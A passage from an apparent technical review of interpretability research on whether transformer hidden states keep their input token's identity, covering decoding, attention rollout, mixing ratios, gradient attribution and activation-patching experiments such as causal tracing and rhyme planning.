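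Jaiswal and colleagues' measurements suggest that the distinction between two input tokens becomes small in the middle layers but survives, contrary to their conclusion that the intermediate layers erase it permanently. The sentences in each pair differed only in the token under test, so in a causal model all earlier positions had identical states. The growing distance near the final layers could therefore only come from a difference that had survived at the token's own position.

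Raw distances are also hard to interpret. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), which studies how a prompt's influence fades as the text continues, compares the difference between two states with the variation caused by the rest of the text. The same comparison makes sense for tokens. A gap of 0.01 between the states for "their" and "there" makes the words easy to tell apart if context barely moves the state in that direction, but is useless if context moves it by 5.

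TIDE's remedy gives the model extra tables of token vectors and lets every layer add a weighted mixture of them to the state. With 24 tables, the one-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4 to 63.7. In a version with eight tables, prediction loss fell by 0.704 nats for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.068 for the most common tenth. The last layer gave the tables about 47% of the available weight for the rarest tokens and 11% for the most common.

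So a model given a fresh copy of the token's identity in deep layers will use it, mainly for rare tokens. But this is only indirect evidence that ordinary models lose that identity. The tables add parameters and give rare tokens more training, and Jaiswal and colleagues argue that rare tokens have poor embeddings to begin with. Better vectors for these tokens would help even if the original identity survived intact.

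### When the next token takes over

The prediction that competes with the input token appears very early. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni) looked for this prediction in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a map from the intermediate state to the model's final prediction. They compared this map with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the intermediate state.

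They divide the layers into three phases:

1. In the first fifth of the layers, the model collects candidates for the next token. The learned map already ranks the eventual output first at roughly 20 to 35% of positions, while the logit lens does so at about 1%.
2. In the next three fifths, one candidate gradually pulls ahead. The learned map reaches about 56%, and the logit lens only 3 to 10%.
3. In the last fifth, the model converts the winner into a form that the unembedding matrix can read, and the logit lens rises to 30 to 50%.

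As with BERT, the gap between the two methods shows that direct comparison misses information that a simple learned map can find, about either the input token or the output token. The early predictions also mean that a state holds information about more than one token almost from the start, although some of these predictions need little context. For example, "Obama" is a good guess after "Barack" in any sentence.

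These phases track the output token, so they don't show whether or when the input token disappears. One measurement found that the vectors layers add are nearly at right angles to the existing state, so layers mostly write new information alongside the old, but they could still erase the token. If the token's component has a tenth of the state's length and is at right angles to the rest, an update that deletes exactly that component has a cosine similarity of only −0.1 with the state.

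At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Lys and colleagues check whether the vocabulary tokens closest to a state include the input token or the next one. This direct comparison can locate the layer where a state starts to resemble the next token more than the input token, but the input token may remain readable long after that.

### Stronger decoders, and tokens that never entered

Decoders that use the model itself can recover tokens from deep layers, where linear probes do worse. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered nearly all of their short prompts from GPT-2's last layer, where the state should be mostly a prediction. With 2,000 candidates per position, increasing the search from 250 steps to 2,000 raised the share of perfectly recovered prompts from about 14% to 84%. Even when the search chose the wrong token, the right one usually ranked near the top.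 The search was fastest for the first token, which has no context before it.

Recovery also works on much longer prompts. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) presents four attacks that reconstruct prompts, including medical dialogues, from the internal states of large language models. The longest prompts had 4,112 tokens, and some of the attacks did not need access to the model's weights. However, these attacks use the states of a whole layer, so they show that the text survives in the layer, but not that each token survives at its own position.

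A decoder can also find a token at a position that never received it as input. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment in which models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families received text one character at a time, so "cat" arrived as "c", "a" and "t". The researchers decoded the hidden states at each layer and checked whether the original whole-word tokens appeared among the top candidates. Between 51.1% and 96.8% of them did, depending on the model and dataset.

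In this experiment, a state at one of the letters of "cat" could be decoded as "cat", even though the word was never an input token. This is the counterpart of erasure in the Llama models, where the last piece of a name becomes hard to decode as the model forms a representation of the whole name. A decoder that finds a word at a position may therefore be detecting something the model assembled there rather than the input token, and only a comparison with the actual input can show which.

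## Attribution measurements: how much of a hidden state comes from its own token?

Brunner and colleagues introduced a gradient-based measure that attributes only about a tenth of a typical hidden state in BERT's last layer to the token at its own position. Yet their decoder identified that token 93% of the time. Other measures attribute a much larger share to the token, mainly because they add up the context's contributions differently.

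### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner and colleagues call their measure Hidden Token Attribution. It estimates how much a hidden state would change if each input vector changed slightly. The gradient of the state at position j with respect to the input vector at position i contains this information for every pair of coordinates. They reduce each gradient to a single size and divide it by the total over all input tokens:

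contribution of token i to state j = ‖gradient of state j with respect to input i‖ / sum over k of ‖gradient of state j with respect to input k‖

The own-token share is the case where i = j. If a passage has three tokens and the gradients of the second state with respect to those tokens have sizes 3, 6 and 1, the second token's share of its own state is 6/10.

For the paraphrase examples that they also used in the decoding experiment, the results were:

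| BERT layer | Median own-token share | Positions where another token contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The examples had 58 tokens on average, so equal contributions would give each token a share of about 1.7%. The input token's share of 10.7% is about six times that. In the last layer, the input token is still the largest single contributor at 70% of positions, although the other tokens together contribute far more.

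The share also depends on the kind of word. From about the fourth layer on, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns did. Labelling a position by its token is therefore less misleading for a noun like "parties" than for a determiner like "the".

Most of the context came from nearby tokens, even in the last layer, though distant ones gained influence with depth. In one of the exceptions, a sentence about a business that "doesn't fit" a company's growth strategy, the late-layer states at "fit" drew on its object, "strategy", and on the word "fit" in the paraphrase that followed. The measure counts this second "fit" as context. Because many words appear twice in a dataset of paraphrases, the own-token share probably understates how much of a state is about the word itself.

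### How a small share can identify a token

At every layer, the percentage of positions where another token contributed most was higher than the decoder's error rate. In the last layer, the percentage was 30% and the error rate was 7%. So at at least 23% of positions, the decoder identified the right token even though another token had contributed more to the state.

This is possible because a hidden state has many dimensions. Suppose each token has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, and a state is the sum of an own-token vector of length 1 and a context vector of length 9. The own-token share is then 10%. BERT's states have 768 coordinates, so if the context vector points in a random direction, its component along any one token's direction is typically about 9/√768, or 0.3. A decoder that measures the state along each candidate's direction gets about 1 for the correct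 token and mostly between −0.3 and 0.3 for the others.

The correct token usually scores highest among 58 candidates. But in BERT's full vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, roughly 30 wrong ones would score above 1 by chance, so this simple decoder would usually fail. A trained decoder can do better by learning to ignore the directions the context tends to occupy.

### Attention rollout

Gradients require a calculation through the whole network. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a cheaper way to trace states back to input tokens, which uses only the attention weights. They call it attention rollout. It represents each layer by a matrix:

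A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W contains the layer's attention weights, averaged over heads. I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream because it leaves every state unchanged. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives an estimate of each input token's share in each state.

If the heads in a causal model spread their attention evenly over all available positions, the third position gives each of the first three tokens a weight of 1/3, which rollout halves to 1/6. The third token also receives the 1/2 from the residual stream, so its share of that position is 2/3 after one layer and 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, after two.

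The first token can reach the third position by three routes in those two layers. It can move there in the first layer and stay (1/6 × 2/3), wait and move in the second layer (1 × 1/6), or go through position two (1/4 × 1/6). Adding the routes gives 0.32. With more layers, the shares at the third position become:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
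| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The first token comes to dominate even though no head gives it extra attention. Position one draws only on the first token, while later positions take in a little more of that token at every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias towards early tokens and recommended correcting for the number of positions each state can draw on. They tested only models without causal masking.

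They also proposed a variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each token to a state. The weakest connection on a route limits how much the route can carry, whereas rollout multiplies the weights of all the connections along it.

Rollout and flow were both tested on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Each input token was replaced in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and the token's importance was measured by how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Raw attention weights matched this importance ranking well in the first layer, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but by the third layer the correlation was −0.11. This fits the way transformers mix information, since each state entering the first layer still represents a single token. In the last layer,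 the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

The methods did much worse on a model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, where the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark that defines the important tokens independently of the model.

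Attention rollout treats every hidden state in the deeper layers as a mixture of input tokens, so it doesn't assume that a position keeps its own token's meaning. It does assume that an attention weight equals the fraction of information that moves, and that the residual stream always accounts for half of the result.

### How much each layer mixes

The second of these assumptions is far off for BERT. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of each attention block exactly into a part that comes from the position's own previous state and a part that comes from other positions. They then compared the lengths of the two vectors:

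mixing ratio = ‖part from other positions‖ / (‖part from other positions‖ + ‖part from own position‖)

The average for the 12-layer BERT depends on how much of the block the calculation includes:

| What the calculation includes | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and the lengths of the vectors that heads copy | 85.2% |
| Attention weights and a fixed half for the residual stream, as in rollout | 48.6% |
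| Actual vectors from attention and the residual stream | 22.3% |
| The same, plus the rescaling step (layer normalisation) | 18.8% |

For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the last figure was 16.2%. So attention weights alone make mixing within a layer look about five times as strong as it is.

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how little attention adds. The matrices that heads use to copy information tend to shrink it in the larger BERT models, and heads often put large weights on positions from which they copy only a short vector. The rescaling step then reduces attention's contribution further.

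The ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across individual positions and layers. As expected, it was higher for masks, since BERT has to infer the missing word from context: 19 to 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15 to 20% overall. Frequent words also took in more context than rare ones, which matches the low own-token shares of determiners and prepositions, but this frequency effect disappeared or reversed in the smaller BERT models.

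### Reconciling 81% with 10.7%

A mixing ratio of 18.8% means that about 81% of a state comes from the state at the same position one layer earlier, but that earlier state already contains context. If each of BERT's 12 layers keeps 81%, about 8% remains from the original token, which is close to Brunner and colleagues' 10.7%. Rollout assumes that each layer keeps half, which would leave less than 0.03%.

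The two measures agree partly by luck, because they differ widely in the first layer, where no context has built up yet. Brunner and colleagues found an own-token share of 30.6% there. Kobayashi and colleagues' method gives a much higher share, even though it finds somewhat stronger mixing in early layers than in late ones.

The results differ partly because the two papers add up the context differently. Brunner and colleagues add the sizes of the other tokens' contributions, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the contributions as vectors and measure the length of the sum. When vectors point in different directions, their sum is shorter than the total of their lengths.

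If the 57 other tokens in an average example share the remaining 69.4% equally, each contributes a vector of length 1.22. If these vectors are all at right angles, their sum has a length of 1.22 × √57, or about 9.2, and the own-token share is 30.6 / (30.6 + 9.2), or 77%. If all the context came from two neighbours instead, the same calculation would give 38%. The own-token share of the same state can therefore be about a third or about three quarters, depending on whether the lengths of the context vectors are added individually or the vectors are summed first.

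Kobayashi and colleagues also object that gradients ignore the size of the input. Suppose a state equals a + 2b, where a has length 10 and b has length 1. The gradient measure attributes one third of the state to a and two thirds to b, because the state is twice as sensitive to b. But the contribution from a has length 10, while the contribution from b has length 2. Gradients do, however, include the feed-forward blocks, which Kobayashi and colleagues leave out.

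Later methods were designed to avoid these gaps. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) zeroes the vector that heads copy from one token and measures how much the output of the whole layer, including the feed-forward block, changes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) replaces the attention weights in rollout with measured contributions. Its method, ALTI, outperformed every other input attribution method it was compared with on two common tests of whether an explanation matches what the model uses. It also did much better than rollout using Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements. Multiplying across layers, as rollout does, is therefore useful if the numbers for each layer are accurate.

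### Overwriting in a causal model

The evidence so far comes from models that read the whole sentence. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) examines a causal model, GPT-2 Medium, and separates its residual stream into the token's embedding and a contextual part. The embedding is about 3.1 long throughout, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The embedding's share of the sum of the two lengths therefore falls from 33% to 24%.

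The embedding and the contextual part have a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so the contextual part points partly away from the embedding. If this value holds at layer 23, the contextual part would contribute −0.35 × 9.7, or about −3.4, along the embedding's direction, nearly canceling the embedding's own 3.1. The embedding would still be a term in the sum, as the update rule requires, but the state's component in that direction would be only about −0.3.

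This supports the paper's suggestion that context overwrites the token's identity, but there are other explanations. The model may be removing a component that all embeddings share, which would leave the differences between tokens intact. If the contextual part includes everything the layers have added, some of it is information that feed-forward blocks computed from the token itself. The model could have moved the token's identity to another direction.

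### Rollout with a measured residual

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, apply a similar correction to rollout in causal models. They replace the fixed half with a mixing weight λ, which they measure at each layer:

λ = ‖attention output‖ / (‖incoming states‖ + ‖attention output‖)

The matrix for the layer becomes (1 − λ) I + λ W. In the example with three tokens, the own share of the third token depends strongly on λ:

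| Layers | λ = 1 (no residual stream) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

An earlier theory ignored the residual stream and predicted that the first token would gain all the influence as depth increases. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove, under the same assumptions about bounded weights and states, that this happens only if the values of λ sum to infinity over infinitely many layers. If the sum is finite, every position permanently keeps some of its own token. Any constant λ above zero has an infinite sum, so Abnar and Zuidema's version of rollout must also eventually collapse onto the first token. But real models have a few dozen layers, so the size of λ matters more than the limit. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in five models with between 7 and 176 billion parameters, and it fell with depth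 in most of them.

They used gradients to measure how strongly each input position influences the next-token prediction, and compared the results with rollout's predictions. Averaged over 1,000 texts, the measured influence was highest for early and late positions and lowest in the middle. For the largest model, BLOOM-176B, rollout with measured values of λ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this curve. Without the residual stream, the correlation was −0.57. For MPT-7B, the two correlations were 0.88 and −0.43.

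These results are good evidence that the residual stream keeps much of the information at its original position. They don't show how much of any particular state is about its token, because the curves are averages by position and the theory omits the feed-forward blocks.

### Different weights, same output

Another problem with attention weights is that a head can produce exactly the same output with different weights. This would be true even if every state kept its token's meaning.

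Suppose a head attends to three positions and copies a single number from each: 0 from the first, 1 from the second and 2 from the third. All of these weights give an output of 1:

- 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25
- 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45
- 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05

An attention map would show strong links to the outer tokens in the second case and to the middle token in the third, but this difference has no effect because the rest of the model receives the same number each time.

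Brunner and colleagues prove that when a sequence is long enough, the attention weights in real heads can change without affecting the output. BERT's heads combine vectors of 64 numbers, so keeping the output fixed places at most 64 conditions on the weights. The weights must also add up to one, which adds another condition. With 66 or more positions, there are more weights than conditions, so some weights can change. A sequence of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 independent ways to change them.

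In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object that the head must also be able to generate the alternative weights. The head computes its weights from pairs of short vectors, called queries and keys, and the size of these vectors limits the possible patterns. For a sample of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 random alternatives per review, and the head could not have generated any of them. This search is weak because alternatives that the head could generate may be rare. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider ordinary attention weights unfit for interpretation.

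Their objection also doesn't justify the usual reading of attention maps. Part of the actual weights has no effect on the output, whether or not the head could have produced a different set. Brunner and colleagues remove this part and call the remainder effective attention. In the example with three positions, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The first position gets zero because the head copies nothing from it. The values no longer add up to one, and some can be negative, so they are harder to read as shares.

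In BERT, effective attention and raw attention are identical for short sequences and diverge as sequences get longer. Raw attention in the middle layers has a large peak at the marker that separates two sentences, and this peak disappears in effective attention. In one passage about children from military families, removing the ineffective part of attention revealed a link from the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. That "them" and the verb's object both referred to the children. But effective attention still connects hidden states, so the link doesn't show that the state at "them" is about that word.

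### Attention maps after shuffling

Abdelhalim and colleagues make the broadest case against reading attention maps as relations between words. They set out to find heads that connect a specific word such as "Labradoodle" to a general one such as "dog", and then tested whether the method could support such a finding. They report two results:

- By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a state and its token's original embedding had dropped substantially.
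- Attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the scores behind the attention weights or swapped positions.

The first result is weak evidence that the token's identity disappears, because a model can rotate a state away from its embedding without losing any information. Lys and colleagues use a more specific measure, projecting each state onto the line from the input token's embedding (0) to the next token's embedding (1). This can at least distinguish a state that moves towards the prediction from one that moves in another direction.

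The second result gives more reason to doubt attention maps as evidence. If a map looks just as meaningful when the tokens are scrambled, its appearance is not evidence that the head detects a relation between the words. A plausible explanation is that some heads attend by position. A head that always attends to the previous token would often link an adjective to its noun, because the two are usually adjacent in English.

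In their review of the debate about attention, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model. Earlier studies found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect on the output, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes had a large one. Attention maps can therefore be plausible without being faithful.

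However, Abdelhalim and colleagues give no numbers for either attention result. They don't say how far the similarity fell or how they judged that a map looked linguistic. A stronger test would count how often a head's largest attention weight matches a known grammatical relation, before and after shuffling. Without such a count, we can't tell whether the shuffled maps were as structured as the originals.

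Their other experiment is a reason to want the numbers. They trained models to predict properties of words from embeddings and write that the scores were nearly the same with shuffled properties as with real ones. But on the three datasets, the scores were 0.10 with shuffled properties against 0.25 with real ones, 0.06 against 0.18, and 0.30 against 0.74.

They also attribute the loss of token identity to mixing in the residual stream, whereas Herasimchyk and colleagues find that the residual stream limits mixing. The second account fits the update rule better, since only attention moves information between positions. The two papers share an author, Sören Laue.

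### Which attribution methods need persistence

Only some of these methods depend on the persistence assumption:

| Method | Does it need persistence? |
|---|---|
| Attention map at a deep layer, presented as links between words | Yes |
| Attention to a position, summed over layers | Yes |
| Mixing ratio for a single layer | Only if the position's previous state stands for its input token |
| Attention rollout | No, but it needs accurate weights for each layer |
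| Gradient taken back to the input vectors | No |
| Replacing an input token and measuring the change in output | No |

Summing attention over layers is especially risky because what a position represents can change between layers. In "John hates parties, Mary loves them", the state at "parties" may be mostly about the noun in an early layer and mostly about John's attitude in a later one. Adding the attention that the position receives in both layers would then count both as attention to "parties".

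Gradients with respect to the input avoid this problem. To explain a particular output, Brunner and colleagues recommend multiplying the gradient by the input vector. The product accounts for the vector's size and shows whether the token raised or lowered the output. But gradients describe only the effect of small changes, and replacing a whole word can have a very different effect.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic used in 2025 to trace computations in language models, break hidden states down further. Each node is a feature at one layer and position, and each feature is a learned component that responds to a particular kind of content. The edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and at its effects on the output. A graph for the sentence about John could contain a feature for "negative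 attitude" at the comma, with an edge leading back to "hates".

The calculation doesn't need to assume that a position keeps its token's meaning, because the position is only a coordinate and each feature has its own label. A researcher who groups all the features at a position and treats them as the model's representation of that token does make this assumption. These graphs also hold the attention weights fixed, so they can show what a head copied from the comma but not why the head attended to it.

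## Interventions: where the model stores what it later uses

Models often store information for later use at positions whose own tokens have little to do with it, such as the comma after a clause or the last fragment of a name. The evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change a hidden state during a run and measure the effect on the output. In the same experiments, the positions of content words also kept much of their influence on the output.

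### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. To find where a model stores John's attitude to parties, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write two prompts with the same number of tokens that differ only in the attitude, such as "John hates parties, ..." and "John loves parties, ...". Both end in "John feels very".
2. Run the model on the "loves" prompt and record the hidden state at every position and layer.
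3. Run the model on the "hates" prompt, but replace the state at one position and layer with the recorded one. All later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary "hates" run.
5. Repeat this for every position and layer.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "excited" minus its score for "nervous", before the model converts scores into probabilities. Suppose the difference is −2 in the "hates" run and +2 in the "loves" run. If patching the comma at layer 15 raises it from −2 to 0, the patch has half the effect of changing "hates" to "loves".

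The results for two positions follow from the architecture. The first "John" comes before the verb, so its state is the same in both runs and patching it changes nothing. Patching the verb before the first layer is the same as changing the prompt, so it has the full effect. In deeper layers, the effect of patching the verb shrinks if later positions no longer depend on it for the attitude, and the effect grows at the positions that now supply the attitude. Patching at each layer therefore shows where a position's causal effect starts and stops.

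Ablation is a related intervention that removes information instead of exchanging it. Researchers set a state to zero, replace it with an average state, or remove only its component along one direction.

### Why researchers sometimes freeze attention

An attention head copies different content from a patched state, and it may also give that state a different weight, because heads compute their weights from the states.

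To measure only the content stored at commas, Tigges and colleagues kept the attention weights from the original run and patched only the value vectors at the commas, which are what attention heads copy from each position. If the weights had been free to change, attention could have shifted from the altered commas to other positions.

As with attribution graphs, freezing attention hides any information whose function is to direct attention. If the state at "John" helped attention heads find the clause about him, changing that state while attention is frozen would not change where the heads attend, and the position would seem less important than it is.

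### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues ran this experiment on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that describe two people's attitudes to parties and mention an invitation to a gala, and asked how one of the two feels. Each attitude appears in a short phrase that ends in a comma.

| Patched value vectors | Change in logit difference |
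|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including their commas | −75% |
| Phrases without their commas | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas therefore mattered about as much as all the words before them, so a researcher who assumed that the sentiment stayed at "hates" would miss about half of the measured effect.

The information also moves on from the comma. Some heads attend mainly to the comma after the clause about the person in question, and less to the clause's words. These heads tend to write to the second "John" and to "feels", near the end of the prompt, where later heads read from. The second "John" can therefore contain John's attitude, although the first cannot.

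Distance seems to increase the reliance on punctuation. In another version of the prompts, each attitude ended in a full stop, followed by irrelevant sentences about things like a red hat. Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of patching the full stops with that of patching the phrases before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
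| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The ratio alone doesn't show whether the full stops became more important or the words became less important. The starting value of 0.29 is also far below the ratio for commas, 37/38 or 0.97. The two sets of prompts differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to assume that every punctuation mark stores the same amount.

The result was similar on real text. Tigges and colleagues took one-sentence film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every position and layer lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, while removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, even though the reviews were not chosen for having commas after an opinion.

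Replacing each comma's entire state with an average comma state caused a 19-point drop, almost the same as removing only the one direction. This suggests that, for this task, most of the information the model used at commas was a summary of sentiment.

### Facts at the end of a name

Factual recall gives a different kind of example, because the information comes from the model's weights instead of the prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, patches from an intact run into a damaged one:

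1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, random noise in the embeddings of "Space Needle" usually makes the model fail.
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but one hidden state gets its clean value back.

The indirect effect of that state is:

indirect effect = P(correct answer, restored run) − P(correct answer, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. States just before the prediction also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

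*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives an example in which "Space Needle" splits into the tokens "Space", "Need" and "le". The position that matters most for recalling "Seattle" would therefore be labeled "le".

Most of the effect at this position comes from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When Meng and colleagues fixed the feed-forward outputs at the name's last token to their corrupted values, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped. This indicates that states in the lowest layers act through the feed-forward blocks above them.

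*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. It also found that attention in the earliest layers has a strong effect at the name's last token, probably because the model assembles the name from its pieces there. This fits the finding that Llama models erase information about a name's separate tokens at its end.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information leaves that position. Their method, attention knockout, blocks attention from the final position to other positions without directly changing the hidden states. They applied it in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. Attention knockout tests which transfers of information the model needs, whereas tracing tests which states can restore an answer.

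The experiment used about 1,200 facts that each model answered correctly. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, mainly when the blocking was in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to gather information about the relation first and then use it to retrieve the answer from the subject.

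Geva and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to the state at the last token of the name. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in a late layer of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia paragraphs about it, compared with 4.1% for the average embedding of the name's tokens. They switched off different parts of the layers and traced most of this increase to early feed-forward blocks.

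Some of the answer comes from positions other than the subject's. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that attend from the final position mostly to the relation words and promote many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. For "is in the city of", such a head could raise the scores of many cities, while other heads supply the information that favours Seattle.

These results support a modified form of the persistence assumption. The state at "le" is still about the subject, the Space Needle, but not about the token "le" itself.

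Causal tracing locates positions more precisely than layers, because researchers tracing feed-forward outputs usually restore several adjacent layers at once, ten in the Space Needle example. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* also reports surprising differences between the results of causal localisation and knowledge editing. A strong tracing effect at a layer is therefore poor evidence that changing that layer's weights is the best way to change the fact.

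### Truth and context at punctuation

When a statement's truth depends on its last word, a causal model can't determine it before reading that word. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a linear direction, and they localised this representation to certain hidden states. It can be read at the punctuation that ends the statement, among other places.

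In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the preceding text each position contains. They combined the states from all layers at one position and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. This is consistent with the low own-token shares of function words in BERT.

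To test whether models use this information, they also deleted such tokens from prompts. They used exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, and BABILong, which scatters facts through long texts. For Llama-3-8B, the accuracies were:

| Deleted from the prompt | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
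| Only tokens that GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3% | 36.0% |

Storage at these positions could explain the losses, but so could simpler causes. Punctuation and function words also mark sentence structure, and models are trained on little text without them. Asking GPT-4o to preserve the meaning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the text is still unusual. The sentiment experiments are stronger evidence for storage because they leave the comma in the prompt and change only its state.

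### Planning a rhyme at a line break

A line break can contain information about a word that the model hasn't written yet. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, such as one whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit".

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the intervention. Features for candidate rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers suppressed the features for the planned word and activated those for a different word. The new word appeared in the generated line in 70% of 25 poems. Intervening at other positions had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

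Later work on open models has mostly failed to reproduce this. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used five pairs of first lines with different final words, such as "dark" and "night". They patched either the rhyme word or the line break and counted how often the second line adopted the other rhyme. With all layers patched at once, the results for the largest models and one smaller Gemma were:

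| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break to store the rhyme. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect at the rhyme word fell sharply around layer 30 and the effect at the line break rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. Patching the rhyme word at every layer still works in this model because it changes the rhyme information in the early layers, before that information moves to the line break.

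Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of them put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word when computing the state at the line break. Changing only the path from the rhyme word through the five heads to the line break made the model produce the other rhyme 57% of the time. That is 90% of the best result from replacing the whole state. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

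Probes were misleading for the other models. They could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models still relied on the rhyme word itself. As with the traits that Bogdan and Lindsey decoded from a later character's tokens, the information was present, but the models didn't use it for this task.

Two other papers support this. Ma and Rui report that Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors in *What's the plan?* and found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters also keep the rhyme at the last word of the line. Jacopin first reported a successful replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but the intervention worked at the final token of the prompt. In further experiments, the same intervention at the line break had no effect.

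Scale alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Five pairs of prompts are also a small sample, and the success rate at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% across them.

### Meaningless filler tokens

If positions can store results unrelated to their own tokens, adding meaningless filler tokens might give a model more room to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) note in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that in early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and maths benchmarks with filler than without it.

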